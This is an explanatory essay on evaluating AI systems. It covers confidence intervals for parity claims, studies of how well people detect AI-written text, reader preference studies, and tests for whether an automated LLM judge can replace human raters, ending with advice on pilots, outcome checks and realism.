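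Suppose raters choose between a chatbot's answer and an adviser's, and a team counts a chatbot win rate of 45% to 55% as parity. If the chatbot wins 50 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 60%, so the chatbot could be clearly worse. If it wins 500 of 1,000, the interval is about 47% to 53%, which supports parity among raters like these.

A large sample doesn't help if the raters can't see the difference. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers to read five texts each and judge whether a person or a language model had written them. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes. The half who saw texts by GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time, and the half who saw texts by the newer GPT-3 were right 49.9% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Even so, they were confident in about half of their verdicts. In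 their explanations, they mentioned grammar, style and other matters of form almost twice as often as content, and they cited the same features as evidence of both human and machine authorship.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 other workers. One group read advice on what to look for, another practised on three texts with explanations, and the third practised on three pairs of texts. The best result was 55%. Only practice on single texts produced a significant improvement overall, and that improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes alone.

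The GPT-3 result is fairly precise, with a margin of error of about two percentage points from 1,950 verdicts. But it applies to untrained workers who read quickly, and it doesn't show that GPT-3 wrote as well as people. The separate group that read GPT-2's texts had barely distinguished them from human writing either, so workers recruited in this way were poorly suited to detecting a smaller difference.

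### What experienced readers notice

GPT-3 is long obsolete, but later studies show that accuracy in detecting AI text depends heavily on the reader. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Readers who were told after each pair whether they were right became significantly more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. Readers who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

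Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, that experience with language models made a large difference to how well people detected AI-written articles. Nine people first judged the same 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written. The five who often used them flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones, without any training. These five judged 300 articles in all, including some by newer models and some that the researchers had disguised, and their majority verdict was wrong once.

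Five readers are too few to show how common this skill is, but enough to show that the texts differed in ways a person could see. The readers' accuracy also varied. One caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of its disguised ones, so a study using only this reader would have reached the opposite conclusion.

Most people still do poorly at telling AI output from human work. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices, and found accuracy generally close to chance. Only 8 of the 34 estimates were significantly above it. But Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, ignoring how many items each one judged, so a study with only a few raters could never count as significant, however accurate they were. In one such study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy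 course identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet its estimate is not among the eight.

AI models can detect differences between texts that most people miss. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models now recognise AI-written text as well as specialised detectors do, and can often name the company whose model wrote it.

However, readers can recognise a machine's text without finding it worse. Russell and colleagues' readers relied heavily on words that AI overuses, such as "crucial", which a reader might not mind. Clark and colleagues recommend judging how useful a text is instead of how human it seems.

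*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) measured preference directly. Graduates of leading creative writing programmes and three AI models wrote short passages in the style of 50 famous authors. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. The percentages below are converted from the study's odds ratios.

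| How often readers chose the AI's passage | 516 general readers | 28 readers with writing degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, ordinary prompting | 51% | 29% |
| Better written, ordinary prompting | 57% | 27% |
| Closer to the author's style, after extra training | 80% | 74% |
| Better written, after extra training | 70% | 58% |

On style, the general readers' figure for ordinary prompting has an interval of about 49% to 53%, which would count as parity under the statistical procedure alone with a five-point margin. Yet the readers with writing degrees clearly preferred the human passages, and they agreed with each other far more (a kappa of 0.58 against 0.10). They had written the human passages, though none judged their own, so they may have shared a taste for their own kind of writing. But they were not simply loyal to human writers, because after the researchers trained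 ChatGPT on an author's complete works, they preferred its passages too.

A parity claim should name its raters, as in "general readers saw no difference in style". To support a stronger claim, a team should include some pairs in which one output contains a planted error. If the raters miss it, their ties on other pairs are weak evidence of parity. The planted errors must resemble the faults that matter, because raters who pass a test on single sentences can still miss errors that only the whole document reveals, as happened with the 2018 translation claim.

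### Replacing raters with an automated judge

The claim that an automated judge can replace human raters is another parity claim. Developers often support it by showing that the judge agrees with people almost as often as people agree with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader for GDPval that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If all the disagreement comes from independent errors, the grader is right 75% of the time and the experts 82%. Agreement figures alone can't show whether the grader is accurate enough to replace the experts.

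Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a rule for deciding. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the automated judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Ana, and checks on each item whether Ana or the judge is closer to the remaining people's labels. A tie counts for both.
3. A statistical test checks whether the judge does at least as well as Ana, minus a margin that reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
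4. The researcher repeats this for each person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

Suppose that out of 100 items, Ana is closer on 15, the judge is closer on 10 and they tie on 75. Ana leads by 5 points, with a standard error of about 5 points. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 20 points for experts, and the judge then wins easily against Ana. They suggest 10 points for crowd workers, and with that margin it doesn't win. A judge that is probably slightly worse than an expert can therefore pass. A team with thousands of answers to grade may reasonably accept that, but passing doesn't show that the judge is as good as the expert.

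The test needs the same people to label many items, which is rare in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's and recalculates agreement (alpha). By default, the judge passes if we can be 95% confident that disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10%.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of 201 combinations. The pass rate rose to 47% when each model could use whichever of several prompting methods worked best. The higher figure is probably too high, because trying several methods gives a model several chances to pass by luck. A team that picks a prompt this way should test it again on new items.

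### Why weak human labels undermine these tests

A judge can pass such a test because the human raters are unreliable. If a judge that gives random labels replaces one of three raters, only one of the three pairs of labels still comes from two people, so agreement falls to about a third of its former level. The table compares that loss with the loss that Omar and colleagues' test allows.

| Human agreement (alpha) | Agreement with a random judge | Loss | Allowed loss |
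|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The random judge fails in the first two rows but passes in the last, where human agreement was already so low that the judge could barely reduce it. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that random judges began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

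High agreement among raters doesn't make the test safe either. If all the raters overlook missing deadlines, a judge that also overlooks them will match the raters better than one that notices them. Omar and colleagues could check the test against known labels for one set of images. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. But the people rating those images were right 94% of the time, so this doesn't show what happens when most raters make the same mistake.

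Resnick and colleagues show that judges of different accuracy can get the same score against imperfect labels. Suppose human labels are wrong on 10 of 100 items. A perfect judge will match 90 of the labels. A judge that repeats all ten human errors and makes ten more of its own will also match 90, but it will be right on only 80 items.

They also propose a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined verdict scores as well as the judge. To find it, a researcher sets some raters' labels aside, scores the judge against them, and scores panels of one, two, three or more of the other raters in the same way. In one example, a judge scored slightly below a panel of two, giving it a rater equivalence of 1.96.

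Describing a judge as equivalent to some number of human raters is easier to understand than a kappa, but the number depends on how accurate those raters are. A judge with 90% accuracy would be equivalent to about nine raters with 70% accuracy, if their errors are independent, but to only one rater with 90% accuracy. A report that a judge "equals nine raters" therefore means little unless it also gives the raters' accuracy.

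A team should test its human labels on items with known answers before using them to approve an automated judge. When a task has no right answer, the team should also check the judge against each group whose views matter. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, judges that reflected only the views of the larger of two groups passed at high rates.

### When to check the outcome instead

Ratings are unnecessary when someone can check the outcome directly. Resnick and colleagues give the examples of a biopsy that confirms a tumour and a forecast that comes true or doesn't, and they advise scoring a model against such results when they exist. METR did this when it timed programmers' tasks instead of relying on the programmers' impressions of speed.

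Outcomes that are slow or expensive to measure can still help if a team collects them for some items. A council might check 100 of the chatbot's answers against official documents and have raters judge the same 100. If the raters catch nearly every omission, the council can place more trust in their ratings of the remaining answers.

A check can also be too narrow. A program can pass its tests and still be unreadable, and an answer can contain every required fact and still confuse an applicant. The council could use software to check whether the chatbot's answer includes the deadline, ask raters whether the explanation is clear, and count how many citizens send in a complete application. If these measures give different results, the number of complete applications is the best evidence of whether the chatbot helps people apply, provided that the council randomly assigned citizens to use it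 or not.

### A cheap sequence for untested raters

Suppose a small team wants to claim that a new version of its chatbot gives more complete answers than the old one, and nobody has tested the team's raters. The team can start informally, with staff spending an afternoon asking both versions questions and saving every answer that looks wrong. This may prove that some failures can occur, and it shows what "complete" needs to cover.

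The team then runs a pilot. It pairs the two versions' answers to 40 randomly drawn real questions and adds 20 test pairs in which one answer is a copy of the other with a requirement deleted. Three raters judge all 60 pairs separately, in random order and without knowing which version produced each answer. At three minutes a pair, this takes each rater three hours.

The team analyses the test pairs first. Someone who guesses has about a 0.1% chance of finding the intact answer in at least 17 of 20 pairs, so 17 is a reasonable pass mark. If the raters fall short, the team needs to train or replace them before interpreting the other 40 pairs.

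Suppose the raters pass and the new version wins 36 of the 40 pairs by majority verdict. The 95% interval runs from 77% to 96%, so the team can make its claim without a larger study. If the new version wins only 22, the interval runs from 40% to 69%, which doesn't settle the claim. A full study would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and the team may decide that such a small improvement isn't worth claiming.

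A pilot can also make further testing unnecessary by refuting a claim. If 6 of the new version's 40 answers omit a deadline, the team can drop any claim that fewer than 1% of its answers do so. The team should write down these stopping rules beforehand, or it may be tempted to stop whenever it likes the result.

### The cost of control

Many practitioners object, with some reason, that controlled studies take too long. Each comparison in GDPval took experts over an hour on average, so 780 comparisons would take one person about five months of full-time work. A model may be out of date before such a study ends.

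But the controls differ greatly in how much time and money they take. Hiding names, shuffling the order and saving answers take minutes. Most of the expense comes from skilled raters' time and from detecting small differences, and a team can avoid the second expense by making a more modest claim. Spending more on controls can also be wasteful. Clark and colleagues' most elaborate training raised the payment per worker from $1.25 to $2.25 but barely improved accuracy. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article, so trying out a candidate on 60 articles cost $120, and this quickly showed who could do the task.

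### The loss of realism

Control can also make a study less like ordinary use. In one small study that Ramos reviewed, participants who were told in advance that they might be chatting with a machine identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning. Raters in a controlled study are usually similarly alert, so they may notice faults that ordinary users would miss. This helps a study test whether faults exist but makes it a poorer test of whether users will notice them.

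Teams can often combine control with realism by randomly assigning users a model under a neutral name. This removes the effect of the model's reputation, while users still ask their own questions during their normal work. The trial has to cover the period in the claim, so testing whether nurses still trust a model after three months requires a three-month trial.
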